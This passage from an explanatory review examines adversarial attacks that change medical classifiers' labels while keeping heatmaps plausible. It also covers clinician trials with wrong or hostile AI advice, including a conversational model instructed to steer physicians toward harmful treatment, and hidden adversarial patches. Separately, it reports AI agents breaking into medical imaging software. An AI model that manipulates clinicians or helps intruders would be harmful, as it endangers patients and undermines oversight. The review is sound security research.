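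The attack lowered the average AUC from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the classifier and the explainer. This is much worse than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. At 0.01, a classifier given one healthy and one diseased X-ray rates the healthy one as more likely to be diseased 99 times out of 100.

The heatmaps stayed fairly similar, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.88 on the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and identical images score 1. These scores can't be compared directly with the overlap scores for skin lesions, because matching dark areas also raise SSIM, and much of a typical heatmap is dark. The main results also lack an ordinary attack for comparison, so they don't show how much the heatmaps would have changed if the attacker had ignored them.

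In the skin-cancer study, an image made to deceive one explainer seldom deceived another. But Zhang, Chao and colleagues report that several explainers can agree with one another while none of them reflects the prediction, so a doctor who finds that a second heatmap matches the first has not ruled out an attack.

### The vendor's prototype

The researchers had no access to the prototype's design or parameters. They made altered X-rays by attacking three models of their own, then gave the altered images to the prototype, which produced its own labels and heatmaps. Average AUC fell by 8.6% across the four findings that both systems covered, while the heatmaps' SSIM stayed above 0.88.

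This is the study's most important result for a hospital, because it involves a vendor's system and an attacker with black-box access. But it is much weaker than the results on the local classifiers. If the prototype had started with an AUC of 0.88, an 8.6% fall would leave it at about 0.80. It would make more mistakes, but the attacker would have little control over which patients they affected. The stable heatmaps are also less surprising, since many of the predictions may hardly have changed. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would have helped.

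The paper's methods section describes the system as a research prototype from a commercial vendor, but a figure caption describes it as commercially available software. The first description is more specific and probably right. Either way, the researchers tested the system on public X-rays outside any clinic, so this was a laboratory attack on a vendor's system, not on a product in use.

### Moving the heatmap and keeping the diagnosis

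The researchers also did the reverse, using an explanation-only attack to move the heatmap towards a square in the top right corner of the X-ray, where it would make no medical sense. They ran this attack only on their own classifiers. The table lists the results alongside those of the other tests.

| Test | AUC | Similarity to original heatmap (SSIM) | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local classifiers, diagnosis changed | 0.88 → 0.01–0.05 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.02–0.26 |
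| Local classifiers, heatmap moved | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.32–0.54 | 0.01–0.13 |
| Vendor's prototype, diagnosis changed | 8.6% fall | above 0.88 | – |

The new heatmaps resembled the square quite closely, with SSIM scores from 0.65 for Grad-CAM to 0.94 for input gradients. Grad-CAM was the hardest to manipulate, although its heatmaps differed most from the originals.

A few of the paper's figures are inconsistent, though this doesn't affect the conclusions. The abstract gives the highest PSC values as 0.25 and 0.12, while the tables show 0.26 and 0.13. The text gives every explainer except Grad-CAM a similarity to the square of 0.82 or more, but the table shows 0.74 for one of them.

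Two newer attacks also move the heatmap without changing the label. The papers describing them both use medicine to explain why the problem matters, but their experiments used everyday photographs.

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents an attack designed to need very little access to the classifier, only its predictions and heatmaps. The attack takes a photograph that strongly represents the classifier's second most likely label and faintly blends that photograph's most important pixels into the original image. For example, a picture of a dog might acquire a trace of a cat too faint to see. The classifier still outputs "dog", but the heatmap changes.

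Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with random noise. On a vision transformer, the smallest and faintest injection changed one explainer's heatmaps by 26%, compared with 11% for noise. On ResNet-18, the same settings changed them by 11.5%, compared with 15.1% for noise, so part of the effect on that older design comes from the ordinary fragility of heatmaps. The attacker also can't control which area the heatmap highlights. The attack could make a doctor distrust a heatmap, but it is poorly suited to producing one that supports a false reason for the diagnosis.

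*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) presents X-Shift, an attack meant to change a model's heatmap without changing its prediction. It targets CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP divides an image into square patches, and its heatmap shows how closely each patch matches the label. X-Shift alters the image so that individual patches resemble the attacker's chosen text, such as "ground", while the image as a whole still matches "bench". The researchers measured the overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, so lower figures mean larger shifts.

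| Photographs | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The columns are three versions of CLIP. Each heatmap marks the same number of patches, so an IoU of 0.45 means that roughly 62% of the marked patches stayed the same after the attack, and an IoU of 0.87 means that about 93% did. The attack was moderately effective on ImageNet and weak on Flickr30k, where most users would probably see no difference. Babadi and Karimipour conclude that attackers can manipulate explanations "arbitrarily", but these figures don't support that.

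One of the researchers' own checks also counts against their account of how the attack works. They removed the part of the calculation that targets the heatmap and expected the heatmap to stay almost still, but it moved further than under the full attack (an IoU of 0.72 compared with 0.79). The researchers read these numbers the wrong way round. The attack also needs the model's gradients. Anyone can calculate these for CLIP because it is public, but an outsider could not get them from a closed hospital product. The altered images moved the heatmap less when tested on a different version of CLIP.

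Babadi and Karimipour give the hypothetical example of a model that correctly labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia while the heatmap points to an irrelevant area, leading the doctor to doubt the diagnosis. They did not test this. For now, the best evidence that someone could do this to an X-ray is the square in the corner from the 2024 study.

### What radiologists noticed

Zhang, Chao and colleagues showed two radiologists 270 pairs of X-rays, each consisting of an original and an altered version, and asked them to pick the altered one. Both had first practised on 150 labelled pairs, and both were authors of the study. The radiologist with 15 years of experience got 121 pairs right, or 44.8%. The one with two years of experience got 63 right, or 23.3%. (The abstract says "less than 44.8%", but the better reader scored exactly that.)

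These scores may not support the researchers' conclusion that the changes are hard to spot and that experience may help. Someone guessing would get about 135 pairs right. The senior radiologist's score is close to that, which suggests guessing rather than skill. The junior radiologist's score is much too low for guessing. If this reader chose an image in every pair, they must have seen some difference between the two but misjudged what it meant and consistently picked the wrong one. The changes may therefore have been visible.

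The test was easier than clinical work in one way, because the radiologists had the original for comparison and a doctor would not. It also left out the most important part, since the radiologists saw no heatmap and made no diagnosis. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice address the separate question of whether a doctor who sees a wrong label would follow it.

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026), Pal, Narayanan and colleagues come closer to this by asking whether the altered X-ray still shows the same disease. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The generator adds noise to an X-ray and rebuilds it, guided by a short text. The attack adjusts the numbers that represent this text until the rebuilt X-ray misleads the classifier. It does not limit how much each pixel can change, and relies on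 the generator's training to keep the result looking like a real X-ray. The attack lowered the AUC of every classifier they tested.

| Classifier | Atelectasis only: before | After | Several diseases: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Most of these classifiers end up with an AUC near 0.5, so the attack mainly makes their output close to random, whereas the 2024 attack reversed it. In the test with several diseases, older attacks that change pixels directly lowered performance nearly as much, to AUCs of 0.50 to 0.56. The new method's advantage is mostly in how the images look. The older attacks left visible grain, while the rebuilt X-rays had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.91 with the originals. Simple countermeasures did little. Compressing the images raised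 EfficientNet's AUC from 0.44 to 0.46, and retraining the model on altered X-rays raised its AUC to 0.54 at best, still far below the original 0.80.

The clinician's diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered X-rays in the atelectasis test and 73.8% in the test with several diseases. For the roughly one-quarter of X-rays in the second test where the diagnosis changed, the generator may have altered the visible signs of disease, in which case a change in the classifier's output was arguably justified. Pal and colleagues call the clinician's reading an initial assessment and want several radiologists to repeat it.

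They did not test any heatmaps, so this is an attack on the label alone. If a clinician can still see the disease, a radiologist who reads the X-ray independently will disagree with the classifier and may catch the error. The risk is greater where the classifier's output takes effect before a radiologist reads the X-ray, for example by moving a patient down the queue or reassuring a primary care doctor like those in the Singapore clinic.

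### How heatmaps fail without an attacker

Medical heatmaps are often poor even when nobody has interfered with them. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. Heatmaps from the model the paper proposes did better.

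Researchers call a heatmap faithful if it marks the areas that influenced the classifier's output, which need not be the lesion. To test this, they delete the marked areas and check whether the classifier's confidence drops. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on a breast MRI classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* and found that the result depends on how the areas are deleted. When they painted the areas black, all the heatmap methods did about as well as a random choice of areas. When they made the classifier ignore the areas instead, every method beat the random choice, and Grad-CAM was among the best. Most of the methods marked the lesion in the malignant example shown, yet their faithfulness scores differed substantially. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

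Heatmaps can also stop matching medical criteria when a classifier moves to a new hospital. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a 2023 study of glaucoma in eye photographs, found that heatmaps for the disease agreed with medical criteria on the researchers' own data but not on photographs from other sources. Developers don't always check for this problem. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024) describes a classifier that detects signs of tuberculosis in the X-rays of immigrants and refugees bound for the United States. Its developers looked at only a small selection of heatmaps, had no expert markings to compare them with, and described this step as exploratory.

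A hospital can find these ordinary failures before it buys a product by running it on a few hundred of its own images and comparing the heatmaps with lesions marked by radiologists. This test would not reveal whether the product is vulnerable to attack, because a product that works perfectly on clean images can still fail on altered ones. A radiologist cannot tell from a single patient's misplaced heatmap whether an ordinary failure or an attack caused it.

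### From the scanner to the screen

All of these attacks work only if someone can alter the X-ray before the classifier receives it. In a typical hospital, the scanner sends a digital file to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores the hospital's images. A copy goes to the classifier, which runs on a local server or in the vendor's cloud. The label and heatmap then go to the viewer on the radiologist's workstation.

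The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published security guidelines for medical imaging systems in 2025, and four co-authors discussed them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), data is at risk at nearly every stage, including the scanner, the archive, the workstation and other software that exchanges images with them. Reza Forghani, who co-wrote the guidelines, also warned about stolen passwords and about the discs and USB drives that carry images between hospitals. He was concerned about theft and malware with discs, but a disc could presumably also carry an altered X-ray.

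An attacker who alters the file in the archive changes what both the classifier and the radiologist see, so the change has to be invisible. If the attacker intercepts only the copy on its way to the classifier, they could alter it as crudely as they liked, because the radiologist would still see the clean X-ray, with a false label and a heatmap drawn over it. This is an inference from how the systems connect, and nobody has demonstrated it on a hospital network. A digital signature added at the scanner could expose both kinds of change if the classifier checks it.

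An intruder with this much access has simpler options, such as swapping two patients' files or editing the result directly. Altering the X-ray is worth the effort mainly if the attacker expects someone to check. A swapped file shows another patient's body, and an edited result may no longer match the classifier's records. A combined attack keeps the right patient's X-ray, with a label and heatmap that appear to match it.

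A recent case shows that intruders can get into medical imaging software. On 20 November 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team described an intrusion by AI agents (summarised in Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 013*). In September, Amazon had found an unprotected server running Cairn, an open-source program that uses AI agents to break into computer systems. The server's logs recorded about 48 hours of attacks on universities in East Asia. Most of the attempts failed. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one that consisted of 148 actions over 16 hours and another that tried more than 30,000 combinations of login details.

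The agents succeeded against MONAI Label, an open-source tool that researchers use to annotate medical images. They found an unreported flaw and were able to write files to the server about 11 minutes after they began to examine the program's interface. Reed points out that they took complete control in a later session, not within 11 minutes as some headlines said. Amazon has moderate confidence that a China-linked group was behind the campaign, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). Constantin's *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added the flaw to its list and that the government told its agencies to patch it. But The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported that no patched release existed.

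This was a real intrusion, but not an attack on a clinical classifier. The targets were universities, and the operator had asked the agents to gain control of a machine, not to alter images. The medical software seems to have been the weakest program they found. Researchers use annotation tools like this to prepare the examples from which classifiers learn, so an intruder there would be better placed to poison training data than to change one patient's X-ray.

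### Who would want to do this

Pal and colleagues write that an attacker might want to hide a disease from the software, trigger false alerts, or alter a patient's estimated risk. They don't say who would benefit, but some candidates are easy to imagine. A person trying to harm a particular patient would want a "normal" label, and so might an applicant whose insurance or travel permit depends on a clear X-ray. A clinic that bills for follow-up scans or a claimant seeking compensation could benefit from a false finding, and a convincing heatmap would help it get past a reviewer. A vendor's competitor might prefer the explanation-only attack, since a few absurd heatmaps could discredit an accurate product. An extortionist could simply claim to have altered an unknown number of X-rays, and the hospital might have to recheck them all.

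Most known attacks on hospitals are motivated by money. Healthcare in Europe cites European figures for 2024 in which ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care, and FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations in 2025. Attackers use ransomware to lock files and demand money, which requires no knowledge of classifiers.

There appears to be no documented case of altered images deceiving a classifier in clinical use. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee, said that "no published data exists on successful attacks" against hospital radiology departments. He added that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to establish without data. The lack of cases probably means that this kind of attack is rare, since criminals have easier ways to make money from a hospital. It is weaker evidence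 that none has happened, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake by the classifier. To tell the difference, the hospital would have to compare the file the classifier received with the one that left the scanner.

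## Physicians tested with wrong or hostile AI advice

A combined attack harms a patient only if someone acts on the false label. The skin-lesion and chest X-ray experiments didn't test whether people would, but in other experiments researchers gave people wrong advice and recorded their decisions. In most of these the advice was simply wrong, but in one from October 2026, the researchers had instructed the AI to mislead.

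### A hostile AI in conversation

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) describe this experiment in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised neurocritical care cases with help from a conversational AI model.

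Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. The researchers instructed the model to steer the physician towards the correct option in one condition and towards a harmful option in the other. Experts had agreed on which options were which. The results cover 2,485 decisions where the model had one of these options to steer towards.

| | Helpful instructions | Hostile instructions |
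|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Other decisions (the remainder) | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

After statistical adjustment, the hostile instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). The comparison group had a helpful AI rather than no AI, so some of the fall in correct decisions probably reflects the loss of good advice. Losing that advice can't explain much of the rise in harmful decisions, unless specialists working alone choose a harmful option far more often than 2% of the time.

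Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something, though perhaps too late. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

Barrit and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise and decision-making authority aren't enough to make conversational AI safe. This matters for any law that relies on human oversight. The result also counts against Vadillo and colleagues' view that an attack can fool an expert only in ambiguous cases, although decisions in intensive care are often ambiguous.

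Physicians don't always follow bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on six difficult decisions about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI system they used did well on average but poorly in complex cases like these. Physicians who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendations. A less prescriptive form of advice, which left more of the reasoning to the physician, led to worse decisions (42.9%).

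The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare their figures directly. But physicians resisted the sepsis system's mistakes and not the hostile model's advice, probably in large part because the hostile model could produce arguments for the harmful option, while nobody had tried to make the sepsis system's mistakes persuasive.

### What carries over to heatmaps

Barrit and colleagues tested a conversational model, which can answer a physician's objection and offer a new argument when the first one fails, whereas a heatmap stays the same. A radiologist also has the scan and can reach a diagnosis without the AI. The hostile model needed new instructions, while a combined attack needs an altered image. The 49% is therefore not an estimate of how often a combined attack would succeed against a radiologist, and the true figure could well be much lower.

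The physicians' lack of suspicion is more likely to carry over. People who use medical software expect it to make mistakes, so they can attribute an odd result to an ordinary error. A successful combined attack would give them even less reason for suspicion.

Products that explain a scan in words would be closer to the October experiment, especially if users can ask questions. The evidence on expertise is a little more encouraging for written explanations. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers received diagnostic suggestions and written reasons from language models. The researchers concluded that expertise may protect readers against reasons that are persuasive but wrong. However, the sample was small, and nobody had instructed the models to deceive.

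### Whether heatmaps improve diagnosis

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* with 457 clinicians who were diagnosing acute respiratory failure. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The biased predictions alone could have caused the whole fall, so this figure doesn't show that the explanations made matters worse. In 2024, Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected both physicians' performance on chest X-rays and their trust in the AI. Dr Yi responded by urging developers to consider how each type affects reliance, the Radiological Society of North America reported.

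The most complete overview is now the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). It covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of which used heatmaps or similar methods. The table shows how often the studies that measured an outcome directly found a benefit.

| Outcome | Studies | Found a benefit |
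|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Explanations made wrong advice safer | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight at low risk of bias. The 68% for better decisions also overstates the benefit of explanations. It includes studies that compared clinicians working alone with clinicians given both a prediction and an explanation, so most of the improvement may have come from the prediction.

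For *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues enrolled 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, and asked each to read 25 brain MRI scans. Six dropped out before the end. The surgeons had to decide whether each scan showed glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a type of brain tumour, or a lower grade. They first gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap. The researchers had compared 16 explainers and chosen the one that best reflected how the model made its decisions.

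The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. The prediction made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002), but the heatmap did not (p = 0.35). The 0.8-percentage-point gain from adding the heatmap equals one extra correct answer for every five surgeons, each reading 25 scans. With this help, the surgeons were about as accurate as the AI alone, which scored 88.0% (22 of 25 scans).

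The surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, and the heatmaps did little to help them find its three mistakes. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the heatmaps' lack of reasons or clinical descriptions. A bright patch over a tumour is consistent with either grade, just as one over a mole is consistent with either diagnosis.

Even without an attack, a convincing heatmap is not a reliable sign of a correct prediction. The surgeons rated how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement, from 0 to 10. In two of the paper's examples, the average rating was 3.13 for the heatmap of a correct prediction and 6.65 for the heatmap of a wrong one. However, Jin and colleagues chose these examples to show such contrasts, and they question whether the official diagnosis is correct for the scan whose heatmap was rated higher. If that diagnosis is wrong, the AI may have been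 right.

Other trials in the review give similar results. When an emergency department added an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps to its routine reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19, its 45 physicians didn't change their diagnoses. This is one of the few results from clinical practice. In an experiment on breast cancer, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In another study, ten clinicians followed the AI's prediction 86% of the time, even in cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

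Average results can also hide differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but the effect of adding explanations varied among them.

A heatmap can work as a check only if people look at it carefully when the advice is dangerous. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues examined whether physicians do this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024). Physicians assessed six simulated intensive care patients, using a mannequin and patient records, and received AI recommendations that were sometimes unsafe. According to Ud Din and colleagues' summary, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

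### Trials in which explanations helped

Some AI explanations improve diagnosis, such as those given in terms close to dermatologists' own. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence but did not improve their accuracy by a statistically significant amount. A later trial with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found a significant improvement in accuracy over the AI's prediction alone (p = 0.013), regardless of the dermatologists' experience.

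A larger trial tested AI annotations on CT scans of the head. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, and *The Lancet Digital Health* appears to have published the full results in 2026. The 125 participants were radiologists, other physicians and trainees. Each looked for bleeding in 50 patients' scans under three conditions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases. When it was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For a reader who is right 70% of the time alone, that would raise accuracy to about 81%. Part of this gain must come from the prediction, but Gaube and colleagues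 also found that the annotations made people less likely to ignore good advice.

They concluded that ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, also reports that ignoring good advice was the more common problem. This is a serious argument for explanations, because a doctor who distrusts a good system may miss a bleed it found. However, the balance between the two errors depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the CT trial it was right four times as often as it was wrong, so doctors had four times as many chances to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. An attacker who can choose which scans to alter changes that ratio.

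*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that heatmaps can help doctors catch AI errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers had secretly moved the AI's recommendation by one step on a scale like the one radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer.

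AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed altered recommendations in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they made their own assessment first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced radiologists benefited most.

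With only six readers, this trial is much smaller than the CT study. The readings with heatmaps also seem to have come last, so some of the improvement could be due to practice with the same mammograms. In the raw counts, the odds of following an AI recommendation shown first were about 62% lower with heatmaps, but the difference was 44% after statistical adjustment.

The researchers changed the recommendation but apparently left the heatmap as the model had produced it. A radiologist could therefore suspect an error when the recommendation didn't fit the highlighted area. The heatmaps may have halved the errors in this trial because nobody had tampered with them. This matters even more for a combined attack, which is designed to remove the mismatch.

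### Explanations written to win trust

Many studies measure only whether explanations increase trust, which is not necessarily good if the AI is wrong. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that uses measurements such as heart rate, not images, to predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. All three types of explanation increased their trust in the model. An expert had confirmed that all five example patients appeared to be at high risk, so the clinicians were right to trust the warnings. The survey doesn't show whether explanations would also have increased their trust in a false warning.

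A study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 included wrong AI predictions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the results differed between clinicians and lay people. Lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and every type of explanation improved their accuracy, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model increased their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and lay people often found vague reasons more convincing. Clinicians, who suggested possible diagnoses for various skin conditions, resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. The two groups had different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

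*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, February 2026) reports an experiment on explanations written to make wrong answers look right. The researchers recruited 205 people from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw 40 questions from an academic test, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and the researchers removed those that seemed least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave a reason.

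| | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise that participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 versus 4.59). But this holds only for the roughly 65% of answers where participants said they had relied on the explanation. Participants who spotted an error would often have given their own knowledge as the reason, which would exclude those answers. Across all the questions, participants trusted right answers more, by about 0.4 points. The explanations that best preserved trust in wrong answers tended to have a neutral tone and cite studies or statistics.

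The medical result is more worrying because participants trusted wrong answers about biology, medicine and health more than right ones. But they were not clinicians, and they rated their trust instead of making decisions about patients. The experiment also used text, not images or heatmaps. Fan and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in real settings, where people are under time pressure. It could also be smaller, because hospital clinicians have colleagues, medical records and second readings that can expose a mistake.

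In these experiments, an explanation seems to help when it gives the user something to check, such as a marked bleed on a CT scan or a heatmap that doesn't fit the recommendation. The two approaches in the systematic review that made wrong advice safer also encouraged checking. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Ordinary heatmaps often add little to the prediction, and fluent text can persuade people who can't check it. The experiments therefore don't support a general claim that explanations help people decide when to trust an AI, or that they merely add confidence.

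### The missing trial

No trial appears to have asked clinicians to diagnose images altered by a combined attack. Ud Din and colleagues describe none among their 51 studies, and the newer trials used altered advice or the AI's own mistakes. The radiologists described earlier, who tried to spot altered X-rays, saw no heatmaps.

Perhaps the closest experiment to a combined attack had 92 radiologists make 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left the experiment out of their main analysis because researchers had designed the explanations by hand. The researchers probably drew the heatmaps to fit the suggestions, which would make this closer to a combined attack than the trial by Pesapane and colleagues, in which heatmaps halved the errors. However, the mammograms were unaltered.

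An attacker who wants a cancer to go unnoticed may not need a persuasive heatmap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study from July 2026 in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detect, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the finding. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also examined these mammograms less closely. If radiologists respond the same way to an attacked image, a false "normal" label could cause most of the harm by making them look less closely.

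Researchers could test this without risk to patients by using old scans with known diagnoses. Some radiologists would see only a false label, some would also see the displaced heatmap that an ordinary attack produces, and others would see the label with the heatmap from a combined attack. If radiologists missed more diagnoses under the combined attack than under the ordinary one, the difference would show how much protection they lose when an attacker controls the heatmap.

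## Traffic signs and driving cameras: attacks in the physical world

People may read an explanation remotely or after the event, but hardly anyone reads one in the seconds before a car brakes or swerves. A remote assistant may help a driverless car that has stopped in front of something it can't identify. A test engineer reviews recorded errors before a software release, and a crash investigator reviews them after an accident. There seems to be no published study of how these people use heatmaps, so the example below is hypothetical.

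### A crash review that reaches the wrong conclusion

A car drives past a stop sign without slowing and hits a van. The log contains the camera image and the classifier's label, "speed limit 45". The manufacturer's software computes a heatmap from the image. The investigator suspects that low sun may have caused the error, or that someone may have put a printed pattern on the advertising board next to the sign. The investigator expects such a pattern to attract the heatmap, but the heatmap centres on the sign. The investigator therefore concludes that the classifier based its label on the sign but misclassified it, rules out tampering and recommends retraining. The manufacturer then treats the crash as a performance fault rather than an incident under vehicle cybersecurity rules, and nobody inspects the board.

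Some invented figures show where this reasoning fails. Suppose the investigator starts with a 10% suspicion of tampering. The heatmap centres on the sign in 80% of ordinary errors, but in only 10% of attacks that use an ordinary pattern on the board. After seeing the heatmap, the investigator should put the chance of tampering at

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.014$$

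or 1.4%, which is a fair reason to look elsewhere. But if the attacker designed the pattern to keep the heatmap on the sign, the heatmap may centre there in 80% of attacks too. The chance of tampering then stays at 10%, and the investigator has learned nothing from the heatmap.

A sticker on the sign causes the same problem without special design, because the heatmap should highlight the sign anyway. Grad-CAM is usually too coarse to separate the sticker from the sign. For a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grids in a ResNet have only 7 by 7 positions, so a distant sign may fit inside a single position. The investigator would do better to photograph the sign and its surroundings and check what other cars recorded on the same road.

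### Why a printed patch shows up, and how researchers hid one

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image that an attacker fills with any pattern. The pattern can be easy to see, since the attacker relies on people taking it for a sticker or an advertisement. Because the attacker can change only that area, the patch must supply strong evidence for the false label. Grad-CAM highlights the positions that contribute most to a label, so it normally highlights the patch.

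Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, built patches to produce a false label without showing up in that label's heatmap. They used the same kind of joint objective as the skin-lesion attack, with a penalty for any part of the heatmap that fell on the patch. The main test used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen false label. The patch took up about 8% of each picture, in the top left corner, where it rarely covered the main object.

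They measured the share of the heatmap's total intensity that fell inside the patch. A completely even heatmap would score about 8%.

| Classifier | False label achieved: ordinary patch | False label achieved: hidden patch | Heatmap inside patch: ordinary | Heatmap inside patch: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 77.88% | 76% | 7% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 90.3% | 62% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71% | 5% |
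| GAIN | 94.3% | 94.7% | 38% | 3% |

On VGG19, hiding the patch reduced the attacker's success by 22 percentage points. But most of the failures still produced a wrong label, just not the one the attacker wanted, and only 3% of the photographs kept their original label. GAIN is the most surprising row. Its developers had trained it on outlines of the objects so that its heatmaps would be more accurate, and hiding the patch there cost the attacker nothing. (The researchers tested it on a different set of photographs, with the least likely label as the target.)

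A heatmap with an obvious hole over the patch might arouse suspicion, so the researchers made another version that drew some of the heatmap to the opposite corner to make it look more even. This version produced the false label in 83.5% of attempts, with 15% of the heatmap inside the patch.

Patches designed against Grad-CAM also partly worked against an explainer that slides a small black square over the image and records how far the score drops. The share of its heatmap inside the patch fell from 80% to 32%. That is still about four times the share in an even heatmap, so an investigator using both explainers would probably notice the patch.

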